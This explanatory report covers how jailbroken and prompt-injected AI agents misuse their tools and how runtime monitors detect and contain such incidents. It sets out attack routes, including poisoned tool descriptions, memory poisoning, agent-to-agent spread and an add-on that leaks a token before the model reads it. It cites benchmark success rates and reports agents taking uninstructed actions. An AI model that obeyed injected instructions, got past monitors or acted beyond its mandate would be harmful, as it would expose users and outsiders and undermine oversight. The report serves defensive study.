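# Tool misuse by jailbroken AI agents: how it is detected and contained before users are harmed

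## What is a jailbroken agent incident, and when does it count as contained?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools, read the results and choose the next step until it has finished a task. The tools might be a mailbox, a command shell, a database or a payment system. An agent is jailbroken when an adversary has overcome its safeguards. The danger is that it will then misuse its tools, which means using a tool it is allowed to call for a purpose that its operator or user did not authorise. Containment means stopping such an incident from spreading, for example by ending the agent's session, revoking its credentials and cutting its network access.

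### How an agent acts

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email and can send messages for them. The company is the operator, and each employee is a user. One employee asks the assistant to find the plumber's invoice and forward it to the accounts department.

The model only takes in text and produces text. IT Brew's *How can IT pros keep agents from going rogue?* describes the harness around it as the infrastructure that manages a model's memory, tools and governance. The tools here are three functions for searching the mailbox, opening a message and sending a message. The credentials are the access tokens, in effect digital keys, that the mail server issued when the employee connected the assistant to her account. Typically, the harness holds these tokens and the model never handles them.

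The harness passes the employee's request to the model, together with the company's standing instructions and a list of the tools. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run the search function with particular search terms. The harness checks that the assistant is allowed to search, presents the token to the mail server, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. A second tool call opens the right message and a third forwards it. The model then writes a short confirmation and the loop ends. The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results.

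The model's output has no effect on the mail server until the harness acts on it, so other software has a chance to intervene first. But the mail server receives a valid token, which doesn't show whether the employee wanted this particular message sent. Permission to use a tool does not authorize every use of it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that may have permission to compare offers but not to place an order.

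One request also leads to many actions. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports second-hand that BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, counted about 1.28 million commands that coding agents asked to run over four weeks, from about 132,000 requests. That is nearly ten commands per request, and the person who typed the request presumably never looked at most of them.

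### Jailbreak, prompt injection and uninstructed action

Suppose the assistant sends a confidential contract to an address outside the company. It could do so for any of three reasons, and the mail server's log would look much the same for each.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the assistant's own user. For example, an employee might word a request so that the assistant sends a contract outside the company, even though company rules forbid this and the assistant should refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines "direct prompting attacks" as attacks by the system's primary user. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. NIST adds that direct prompting can also manipulate a model's use of tools when it works as an agent.

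In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. The attacker sends her a message containing instructions for the assistant, and when the assistant reads her mail for some ordinary purpose, it follows the instructions as if they came from her. Cisco describes this kind of attack as arriving through a third-party channel.

An uninstructed action involves no adversary. The employee asks the assistant to get the contract signed by Friday, and the assistant sends it to a lawyer whose address it found in an old thread. Neither she nor the company told it to do that, and nobody hid an instruction in her mail. Agents have taken such actions in tests. Eurasia Review reports that the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 evaluation runs in July 2026, though the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

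Security writers use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. In his definitions, preserved in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection is an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking is an attack on the safety filters inside the model. But Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP's list of security risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. NIST's taxonomy also includes "direct prompt injection", in which the attacker is the user. Containment depends on who the adversary is. After a jailbreak, the company has to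 deal with an employee's account. After an injection, it has to find the hostile message and everyone else who received it. After an action nobody instructed, it has to examine the agent and what the agent was free to do.

### The official definition, and what falls outside it

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance built around this distinction. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI. An executive order requires the term in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, and the term implies nothing about how capable a system is.

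The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the task's scope or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. According to a footnote, actions that result from a prompt injection or from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor count as instructed, and the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The footnote does not mention jailbreaks, but a user who sets out to break an agent's safeguards is surely an adversarial source, so the same reasoning should exclude jailbreaks. Of the three leaked contracts, only the one that went to the lawyer could be a control incident. The National Law Review summarizes the test as whether the agent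 itself departed from its mandate.

A second footnote distinguishes a control incident, where the AI system is the source, from the existing legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into someone else's computer without anyone directing it to. A control incident can also fall entirely outside computer security, and the agencies give unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outside parties as examples.

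The chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, criticized the exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He argued that it overlooks the risk to ordinary companies, which deploy agents that outsiders can inject with instructions, because the guidance is written mainly for laboratories that train and test agents. CISA's own description supports his point about the audience. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the agency as aiming particularly at pre-deployment agents with reduced safeguards. He also objects that the guidance lists the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor but omits identity, meaning the tokens and access grants through which a deployed agent acts.

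BeyondTrust's more practical complaint, which Lebanon24 summarises from an article the company sponsored, is that nobody knows during an incident why the agent is acting as it is. The investigator has an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions, and in that log a hijacked agent looks like a compromised service account working faster. Both companies sell security products and both conclude that identity deserves more attention, so their arguments call for some skepticism. Still, it is hard to dispute that the reason for the agent's behaviour is unknown while the incident is under way.

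*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposes two categories of incident. The first is attacks on AI, with prompt injection as the first example, and the second is harm from misuse or malfunction. Under that scheme, a prompt injection attack on a mail assistant is a cybersecurity incident. NIST has general guidance for those, Special Publication 800-61, but no version yet that deals with agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports plans for one, with a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. It reports no deadlines for either.

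Deployers can use other guidance in the meantime, though it leans towards prevention. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes advice from five governments on designing, deploying and operating agents. CIS, which publishes security recommendations, tells organisations to limit what AI tools can reach and to require human approval before they run code or make high-impact changes. Much of the October guidance would also help with a hijacked agent, since narrow permissions or a working shutdown mechanism would work whatever the cause, and the agencies say their practices may also apply to deployers. The objection therefore applies more to response than to protection, because a company whose assistant has just obeyed a stranger's email must adapt advice written for other situations.

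Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Raunak and Cihon list criminal use of a model under misuse, separately from attacks on AI. McGregor (2026) argued in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the same workshop, that it is a security incident when a hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve. By his test, the employee who talked the assistant into sending the contract caused a security incident, because the company had told the assistant to refuse.

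### Blast radius, exposure window and user impact

Responders have to act before they know the cause, so it makes sense to judge containment by effects.

The blast radius is everything a compromised agent could read, change or send before someone stops it. Permissions set its outer limit. The mail assistant could read every message in the mailbox and send to any address, unless someone has restricted the recipients. In IT-Online's *What the OpenAI incident teaches us about workload identity* (2026), Nicolas Blank of the firm NBConsult warns that an identity with access to several data sources, management interfaces and stored secrets may allow combinations that nobody considered when approving each permission separately. The mail assistant, for example, puts the whole archive at risk because it can both read the archive and send mail to outsiders. For the same reason, according to ExecutiveGov's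 *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop doubted that isolating a single machine would be enough to contain an agent with many connected tools, and wanted containment that follows the agent's authorisations.

The exposure window runs from the first harmful action until the agent can do no more harm. Noticing the incident does not close the window, and killing the process may not either because, according to the TechRadar article, the tokens may still be valid. The longer the window, the more of the permitted reach an attacker can use. If the assistant can send one message every five seconds, a ten-minute window allows 120 messages and an hour allows 720. At that speed, an alert that waits an hour for a human reader may be of little use, and MeriTalk reports that workshop participants worried about this.

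User impact is the actual loss, disclosure or disruption to the people or organisations the agent serves. It can be far smaller than the blast radius, for example if the attacker could reach thousands of messages but took only one. It can also outlast the exposure window, because revoking every token does not make a leaked contract confidential again.

### Four outcomes

An attempt to turn the mail assistant against the company can end in four ways.

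| Outcome | What happens to the contract | Contained? |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the model | The model never outputs the request to send it | Nothing to contain; the safeguards held |
| Blocked before execution | The model outputs the request, and the harness or a separate monitor rejects it | Yes |
| Executed but reversed or confined | The message enters a delay queue inside the company, and an administrator deletes it unread | Yes |
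| Harm to users | The message reaches an outsider | No, however fast the response |

This report does not count refusals as contained cases, because an agent that refuses has not been jailbroken and a refusal depends on the same model the adversary is trying to manipulate. If every refusal counted, a defence could look excellent and still have no way to stop an attempt that succeeds in jailbreaking the model. Blocked actions do count, because something outside the model stopped them. The nearest official term is "near-miss", which the agencies define as an occurrence that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one, though their definition covers only uninstructed actions.

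Whether an action can still be contained after it has been executed depends on the kind of action. An administrator can restore deleted messages from a backup, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment. A disclosure can't be undone once an unauthorised person has read the document, so it can only be contained by confinement, meaning that the copy never reached anywhere such a person could read it.

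Many incidents are only partly stopped. If the assistant attempts 120 messages and the harness stops 119, the outcome counts as harm to users because one got out. The 119 blocked messages still matter a lot to the company, but they belong in the account of how large the impact was. Deciding whether an incident was contained also requires evidence from outside the agent. The TechRadar article advises treating an agent's account of its own conduct as a claim, and keeping logs where the agent cannot reach them. Without such logs, a company may believe it contained an incident because it didn't see the damage.

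### Users and third parties

All four outcomes concern the people and organisations that the agent serves, but an incident can hurt someone else without harming them. Suppose the injected message doesn't touch the company's contracts but makes the assistant send false payment details to the customers of the company's suppliers. The company loses no money or data, at least at first, and the people who pay the wrong account have never used the assistant and may not know it exists.

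Under the agencies' definition, a control incident "may or may not affect an external party". Their guidance also calls for notifying third parties whose systems the agent compromised or exploited to reach another target, according to The National Law Review. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions that four AI laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026, and says that about half reached an outside party. None of the victims it lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Because these cases came from training and testing, they don't give a rate for hijacked agents in ordinary use, but they show how often damage can fall on outsiders.

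Containment must therefore be judged separately for users and for third parties. The reason is clearest in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and is unharmed because she got what she wanted. Those who may have been harmed are the operator, its other users and anyone else affected by the agent's actions.

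## How are agents led to misuse their tools, and how often does it succeed?

An adversary can misuse an agent's tools by getting the right words into the text the model reads, without breaking into the mail server or stealing a token, because the harness will carry out the tool calls that follow. Developers have made this much harder since 2025, and in public tests the most resistant models now withstand nearly all attacks when the attacker gets only one attempt. Attackers can usually try more than once, though, and some models still fail in most test scenarios when they do.

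### Why the attack is possible

The mail assistant's model receives the company's instructions, the employee's request and the text of any message the assistant opens as one sequence. Labels mark where each part begins, and developers train models to rank the company's instructions above a stranger's email. But the model has only learned that ranking from examples, and nothing enforces it the way a mail server enforces a password, so an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

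Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Many writers call it indirect prompt injection, and NIST also calls it agent hijacking. Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the injected instructions can arrive through an assistant's tools as well as its data, perhaps without any input from the user. For example, an assistant that summarises new mail overnight would read a hostile message while the user was asleep.

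The harness also contributes to the problem, because it sends the employee's token with any permitted call the model outputs. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar stresses that the agent follows injected instructions with the user's privileges and that the user never sees the attack. An attacker with no account at the company can therefore act through the employee's account.

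Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone else tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user with no access to them told the compiler to save some of its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

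The compiler stayed within its permissions, but it used its own authority for a write that should have depended on the user's. Engineers can fix a compiler by making each request carry the requester's permission for the file it names. An agent is harder to fix because requests reach it as ordinary prose, and nothing in an email reliably shows whether a sentence is information for the employee or an instruction to her assistant. Some experimental designs separate instructions from data, but McKerchar found none in any mainstream harness.

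### Four routes to the tools

A dishonest user can give the agent a false pretext, such as that a forbidden transfer is part of an approved audit, or split a harmful task into parts that look harmless one at a time. Either tactic can get past the model's training to refuse, because the model usually can't check the pretext and may never see the parts together. The tools at risk are those the user could already reach, plus any that the operator has given to the agent but not to the user. The mail assistant adds little to what a dishonest employee can already do, because it works inside the employee's own mailbox. A customer-service agent that can issue refunds from the company's account offers a dishonest customer much more.

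Jailbreaks succeed far more often when the attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, a company that tests language models, jailbroke GPT-5.2 in 4.3% of cases at baseline and in 78.5% when the attack could run over several turns of conversation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for that model, reports that Astra resisted multi-turn attacks better than earlier models. A model passes the test only if it withstands every attack in a set budget. OpenAI had kept the attackers out of Astra's training and ran the test without the extra filters it uses in production. These gains may not last from one release to the next. In November 2026, OpenAI reported "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) and adjusted what both models refuse.

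Tests like these mostly measure whether a model gives harmful help, not whether an agent completes a harmful task with its tools. Andriushchenko and colleagues built AgentHarm (2024) to measure the second, by giving models simulated tools and openly malicious tasks that take several steps. They found that leading models of the time often complied without any jailbreak, and that models jailbroken with simple methods were still competent enough to complete the tasks.

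An outsider can plant hostile instructions in an email, web page, shared document or code repository for an agent to read. Here the model's learned ranking of instructions fails, and every tool the agent has in that session is exposed. McKerchar uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. The mail assistant has all three by design. McKerchar considers this combination necessary for a useful assistant rather than a configuration mistake, since people want an assistant that reads their data, understands outside information and acts on it.

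An agent chooses among its tools by reading descriptions that the tools' maintainers write in ordinary language, so an attacker can mislead it by hiding instructions in a description. In an example from Microsoft, an agent helps financial analysts with suppliers' invoices, using another company's add-on to check bank details. After the team has approved the add-on, a developer changes its description to include a hidden instruction to collect unpaid invoices and send a summary with the next check. When an analyst asks a routine question, the summary goes to the attacker, while the answer she receives looks normal.

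The approval process fails in this case because nobody reviewed the tool again after it changed. The add-on had no access to the invoices, but the agent could fetch them with the analyst's permissions and pass them to it. A company that carefully restricts each add-on may therefore still expose everything the agent can read. Microsoft's case is an illustration, but the company says the techniques behind it appeared in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents.

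Attackers can also reach an agent's tools through its saved memory or through a second agent. Many agents save notes for later use. If an injected instruction gets into those notes, it loads again whenever the agent starts, so ending the session doesn't remove it. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory to a backdoor and advises companies to log every write to memory as a security event. A second agent can also pass on text that contains the attacker's instructions, and agents that share a database can spread them to systems the company doesn't control. Both routes exploit the assumption that text from inside the system is safe. They expose the tools of whichever session or agent reads the text next, which may have wider permissions than the one the attacker first reached.

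OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and let them find a simulated message board containing messages that urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples. GPT-6 Astra followed them in none, although it still engaged with the board in 27%. The test shows that an agent may follow instructions in messages unrelated to its task, but the 52% rate is weak evidence of how often agents mislead each other in ordinary work, because OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour.

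### What the public competitions found

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) set a pattern for injection tests. It gives an agent ordinary tasks, such as handling mail or making bank payments, and plants an attacker's instruction in the data that the tools return. It records both whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Both scores matter because an agent could resist every injection by ignoring all the data, but it would then be useless to the user.

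Developers can train against a fixed list of attacks, but real attackers change their methods. McKerchar cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all 12 of the defences they tried. Open competitions deal with this problem by paying people to invent new attacks.

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI security, ran a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 anonymised models perform 44 harmful behaviours. Of their 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. Yet in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the company's contests, Zou reported a success rate of 100% across the agents tested. He also found that between 15% and 50% of attacks worked on models other than the one they were written for, so an attacker can practise on one system before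 attacking another.

The two rates are compatible because 3.4% is the share of attempts that succeeded, while 100% is the share of agents that failed at least once against a large group of people with time to keep trying.

### One attempt and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the contest's average rate of 3.4%, that chance would be about 97%.

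Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's tests broke through the model's safeguards 4.7% of the time with one strong attack, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The formula would predict about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The difference is probably because the 4.7% is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Early attempts succeed in the easier scenarios, which leaves mostly harder ones for later attempts.

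Testers can't safely calculate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for one. The true rate can exceed the estimate from a formula that extrapolates from one attempt, because the formula assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, whereas an attacker who studies each failure may improve. Testers have to measure how the success rate changes as attempts increase, and a test that stops at 15 attempts doesn't show what would happen at 1,000.

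The success rate that matters depends on how the attacker reaches the agent. A dishonest employee can keep trying unless the company notices, while an outsider can send a message to many people at once. If each of 1,000 mail assistants had a 0.2% chance of obeying that message, two would obey on average. But the assistants may all run the same model, so one message might work on a large share of them or on none. Either way, detecting failed attempts and blocking the sender helps a lot because it limits the number of attempts.

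### The newest results

Gray Swan later ran a smaller contest limited to prompt injections, in which attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded against every model, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes.

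The company also keeps a benchmark of curated attacks from its contests, and developers now report results on it. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures from July, and OpenAI published its own in September. Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of model safety on 1 December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report its injection results. The main measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

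| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Results from | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 | Schneier |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic, July 2026 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan, December 2026 | iAfrica |
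| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan, December 2026 | Fakti |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan, December 2026 | iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, presumably because the two developers used different selections of attacks. Rates from different sources therefore can't be compared reliably, and these figures don't show that Opus 5 resists attacks four times as well as Astra. Comparisons within one source are safer. Anthropic's reported attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and OpenAI's fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, though OpenAI specifies that it tested Astra with safeguards enabled.

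The widest differences are between models in Gray Swan's tracker. In December, Anthropic's models came close behind Google's, while open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse. A company that runs its own copy of such a model has to supply much of the protection the model lacks. Gray Swan has some interest in good relations with AI laboratories because it does private evaluations for them, but it says it funds the public tests itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, yet Nvidia's Nemotron was the most vulnerable to injection.

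Developers' internal tests give lower rates. In OpenAI's automated injection test, the failure rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with Astra. The attacks come from an automated attacker, introduced in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), that OpenAI also uses in training, and a model will naturally do well against the kind of attacks it trained on. If attempts were independent, a 0.21% failure rate would mean about a 3% chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts, well below Astra's 8.5% failure rate against attacks from Gray Swan's contests. The tests differ in other ways too, but the gap is a reason to give more weight to results from outside attackers.

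Anthropic reports an even better result for agents that use a web browser. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, no successes in 129 independent trials is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The result is also for Anthropic's own software, and another company's harness might not offer the same protection.

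Other testers have found far higher rates. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026), a benchmark from the AI-security company Alice, tested eight leading models on 147 hostile scenarios drawn from office work in seven industries, and every model failed most of them. Alice has a commercial reason to publish alarming numbers, just as developers have a reason to publish reassuring ones, but the choice of scenarios probably explains much of the difference. Attacks will succeed more often in a test built from attacks that already work than in one built from attacks that developers have trained against. VentureBeat compared four developers' published tests in 2026 and found that they used different benchmarks, so a buyer could not rank the models from the published results.

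These rates measure how often a model follows an attacker's instructions. Attacks on a well-protected company may succeed less often, because a harness or monitor can still block the resulting tool call. The rates also don't measure how many people attempt these attacks.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

In April 2026 Google published a study of prompt injections on the public web. Its threat-intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases from known injections. Most of the raw matches were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts explaining how prompt injection works. The teams therefore used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage was out of place, then checked the results by hand.

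Much of what remained was not very dangerous either. Some site owners had hidden pranks that changed an assistant's tone. Others wanted AI systems to recommend their business or to leave the site alone. A few pages tried to steal data, and some carried commands to delete the files of anyone whose assistant obeyed. The researchers judged these to be crude and mostly the work of individuals experimenting or playing pranks. They saw little sign of the more advanced techniques in published research.

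The malicious category nevertheless grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. McKerchar and others have quoted this figure as a sign that attacks now occur outside the laboratory. Google did not publish the number of pages, and if the category is small, as the description suggests, the increase could be modest in absolute terms. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a report from the security company Forcepoint in the same week that also found such attacks on real websites.

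These are all attempts, and Google's figures don't show how often they succeeded, because it examined the pages and not the agents that read them. An attempt succeeds only if an agent visits the page and takes in the hidden text, its model follows the instruction, the agent has a tool that can do what the attacker wants, and no other control stops the call. For example, an assistant that can only summarise text can't carry out an instruction to delete files.

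The study could also understate the problem. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and the search would have missed injections with unfamiliar wording. The study doesn't cover email, where the mail assistant is most exposed. Thousands of agents can read the same hostile page, so even a low success rate could produce many victims.

McKerchar, writing after Google's study, called the threat "still mostly theory" because the best-known examples were researchers' demonstrations and no large company had suffered a widely understood catastrophe. But a successful injection can be hard to notice. In Microsoft's example, every action was within the agent's normal permissions, and the default settings might not have triggered an alert.

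## What does a runtime monitor watch, and how does it decide to intervene?

A runtime monitor is a component, separate from the agent, that inspects the agent's activity while the agent is running and can raise an alert or intervene. For the mail assistant, it might be a program in the harness that checks each tool call, or a service that reads the mail server's logs. Its position determines which activity it can inspect and whether it can stop an action before it happens. There is no settled method for building one. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, describe the best practices, validated methods and shared vocabulary as still at an early stage.

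### Where misuse becomes visible

A monitor can start by scanning the content an agent is about to read, such as an email, for sentences that address an assistant instead of a person. At that point it can't tell whether the model would obey them, and it may flag text that only discusses prompt injections. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, an article by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney for the monitoring company Datadog, mentions agents that only grade stored conversations. Those conversations can contain old injection attempts, so Datadog evaluates these agents separately to avoid pointless alerts.

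Many models also write out their reasoning before they make a tool call. A hijacked assistant might write that it must forward the contract because the email says so, and no later record would show the hijacking as plainly. Traditional monitoring of networks, machines and identities may miss prompt injection, according to ExecutiveGov, so participants in NIST's workshop wanted records of this reasoning. But the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model, and a company that rents a model may receive only a summary of the reasoning or none at all.

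Tool-call arguments are easier to check because they have a fixed structure. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) argues for enforcing security at the tool call, because that is how an agent affects the outside world. Misuse might appear as an unfamiliar recipient, an unusually large payment or a command to delete files. But the arguments, like the mail server's log, don't show whether the employee or a stranger's email prompted the call.

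Tool results show what the agent has just obtained. Datadog built an alert that fires when a session contains both a prompt that looks like an attempt to steal data and a tool result containing sensitive data. The company limited the alert to credentials and certain kinds of personal information because an email address in a tool result is usually routine. The alert shows only that data could have leaked. Responders need a later event, such as a reply or a network request, to confirm that it did.

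A monitor on the host machine can record which programs start, which files they open and which connections they make. This is especially useful for coding agents, which run commands on a developer's computer. It helps much less with the mail assistant, because a message forwarded from one mail server to another may leave almost no trace on the employee's laptop.

Network monitoring can reveal a connection to an unfamiliar site or an unusually large upload. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend routing any network access that an agent needs through a monitored gateway and, where possible, allowing only listed destinations. But encryption usually hides the content, and an agent can leak a contract through the company's own mail server, which any sensible list would include. A gateway also monitors only the traffic that passes through it, and Datadog found agents and other applications that contacted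 model providers directly.

Finally, the systems that the agent acts on keep identity and audit logs of which account used which permission and when. In these logs, misuse might look like an account opening files it has never needed or granting access to a new application. The logs often can't show who was behind the account. If an agent uses an engineer's token to read customer records, the log may name only the engineer. Levine and colleagues recommend recording separately who started the session, which agent requested the action and which identity the receiving system authenticated.

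The TechRadar article objects that the agencies' October guidance leaves identity out of the layers to monitor. This objection matters most to a company that rents its agents, because the vendor holds the trajectory and the audit logs of the company's own mail, cloud and identity systems may be the only evidence the company controls. A laboratory that runs its own agents loses less, because it can inspect the model, harness, host and network itself. Identity logs can't replace those layers, since a hijacked assistant still uses a valid token.

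### The add-on that ran before the model read it

A monitor that watches only the model's inputs and outputs, which are easy to record, can miss malicious activity. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) describes a test that demonstrates this. The researchers had found a malicious add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its stated purpose was to rank users on a leaderboard, but it contained instructions for the agent to send the add-on's website the user's access token for GitHub, a site where developers store code.

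The researchers changed the destination to a site they controlled and ran the add-on with Claude Opus 4.6. The model recognised the attempted theft and refused. The researchers then altered the add-on so that its commands would run while the harness was still preparing the text for the model. The token left the machine before the model had read anything, and the model then replied that it would not run the add-on.

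A monitor limited to the prompt and the reply would have recorded a successful refusal. A check on the model's tool calls would also have missed the theft, because the harness ran the commands without the model requesting them. A monitor on the host could have detected a program obtaining the token and connecting to an unfamiliar site. Datadog sells host monitoring and recommends it in the article, but the argument also applies to other companies' products.

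Organisations can switch off this kind of command for most add-ons through central settings, but they can't rely on the model to catch the rest. In later tests with Opus 4.7, Claude Code ran the add-on without identifying the theft, though the researchers caution that the result may depend on the prompt, settings and model version.

### Rules on a single call

The simplest way for a monitor to decide whether to intervene is to apply a fixed rule to the pending action. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and an action to take if the condition holds. In the paper's example, an agent's attempt to transfer money triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm.

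These checks add only milliseconds, and an auditor can read the rule to see why it fired. But somebody has to foresee the danger and write a test for it. Even the family rule needs a reliable list of relatives. AgentSpec can use a language model to write the tests, but a person then needs to check that they match the intended policy.

Progent blocks any tool call that no rule allows. When the agent proposes a call, the software looks first for a rule that forbids it, then for one that allows it. The rules can cover arguments as well as tools, for example by allowing messages to one person only. Because each task needs different permissions, a language model drafts the initial policy from the user's request, before it has seen any outside content.

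Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The policy therefore expands to allow reading mail and posting to Slack, then narrows so that the agent can post only to that user. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

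An attacker could try to fool the model that updates the policy, so Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one using a solver, a program that can settle logical questions exactly. A new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no calls that the current one forbids. Any other change needs approval. In the Progent paper's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

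The solver only detects that permissions would grow, so the approver must judge whether they should. Both the to-do list and the injected email lead to requests for new permissions, and a careless approver could grant both. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often fail to write.

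Progent assumes that the user is honest, so if a dishonest employee asks the assistant to send out a confidential contract, the drafted policy may allow it. The company can guard against this with a fixed policy that takes priority over the drafted one. Progent also doesn't protect against misleading written answers from the agent, or against misuse that stays within the permissions the task needs.

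### Classifiers and judges

A trained classifier replaces the hand-written condition with a score. Developers label examples of harmful and harmless activity and train a model to tell them apart. The classifier then scores each new prompt, call or result, and the monitor intervenes when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more misuse but interrupts legitimate work more often. The classifier can recognise wording that rule writers did not anticipate, but it may miss attacks unlike its training examples, and a responder can learn little from a score about why the activity was flagged.

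Most classifiers read text, but *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes one that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The classifier aims to detect that a model is about to reveal a credential before the model writes any of it. This requires access to the activations, which a company usually doesn't have when it rents a model from a vendor.

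A second language model can also judge whether the agent's next call serves the user's request. The harness gives it the request, the company's rules and the agent's recent activity. Unlike a fixed rule, the judge can take meaning into account, for instance by recognizing that confirming a delivery date has nothing to do with reading a contract. It is slower and more expensive than a rule, though, and may give different answers to the same question.

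The judge is also vulnerable to prompt injection if it reads the attacker's text. Levine and colleagues give the example of a stored conversation containing a command for the grading model to ignore its instructions and approve an unsafe response. Their grading models can't call tools, so the worst outcome is a wrong score, but in a blocking monitor, a wrong score lets the harmful call through.

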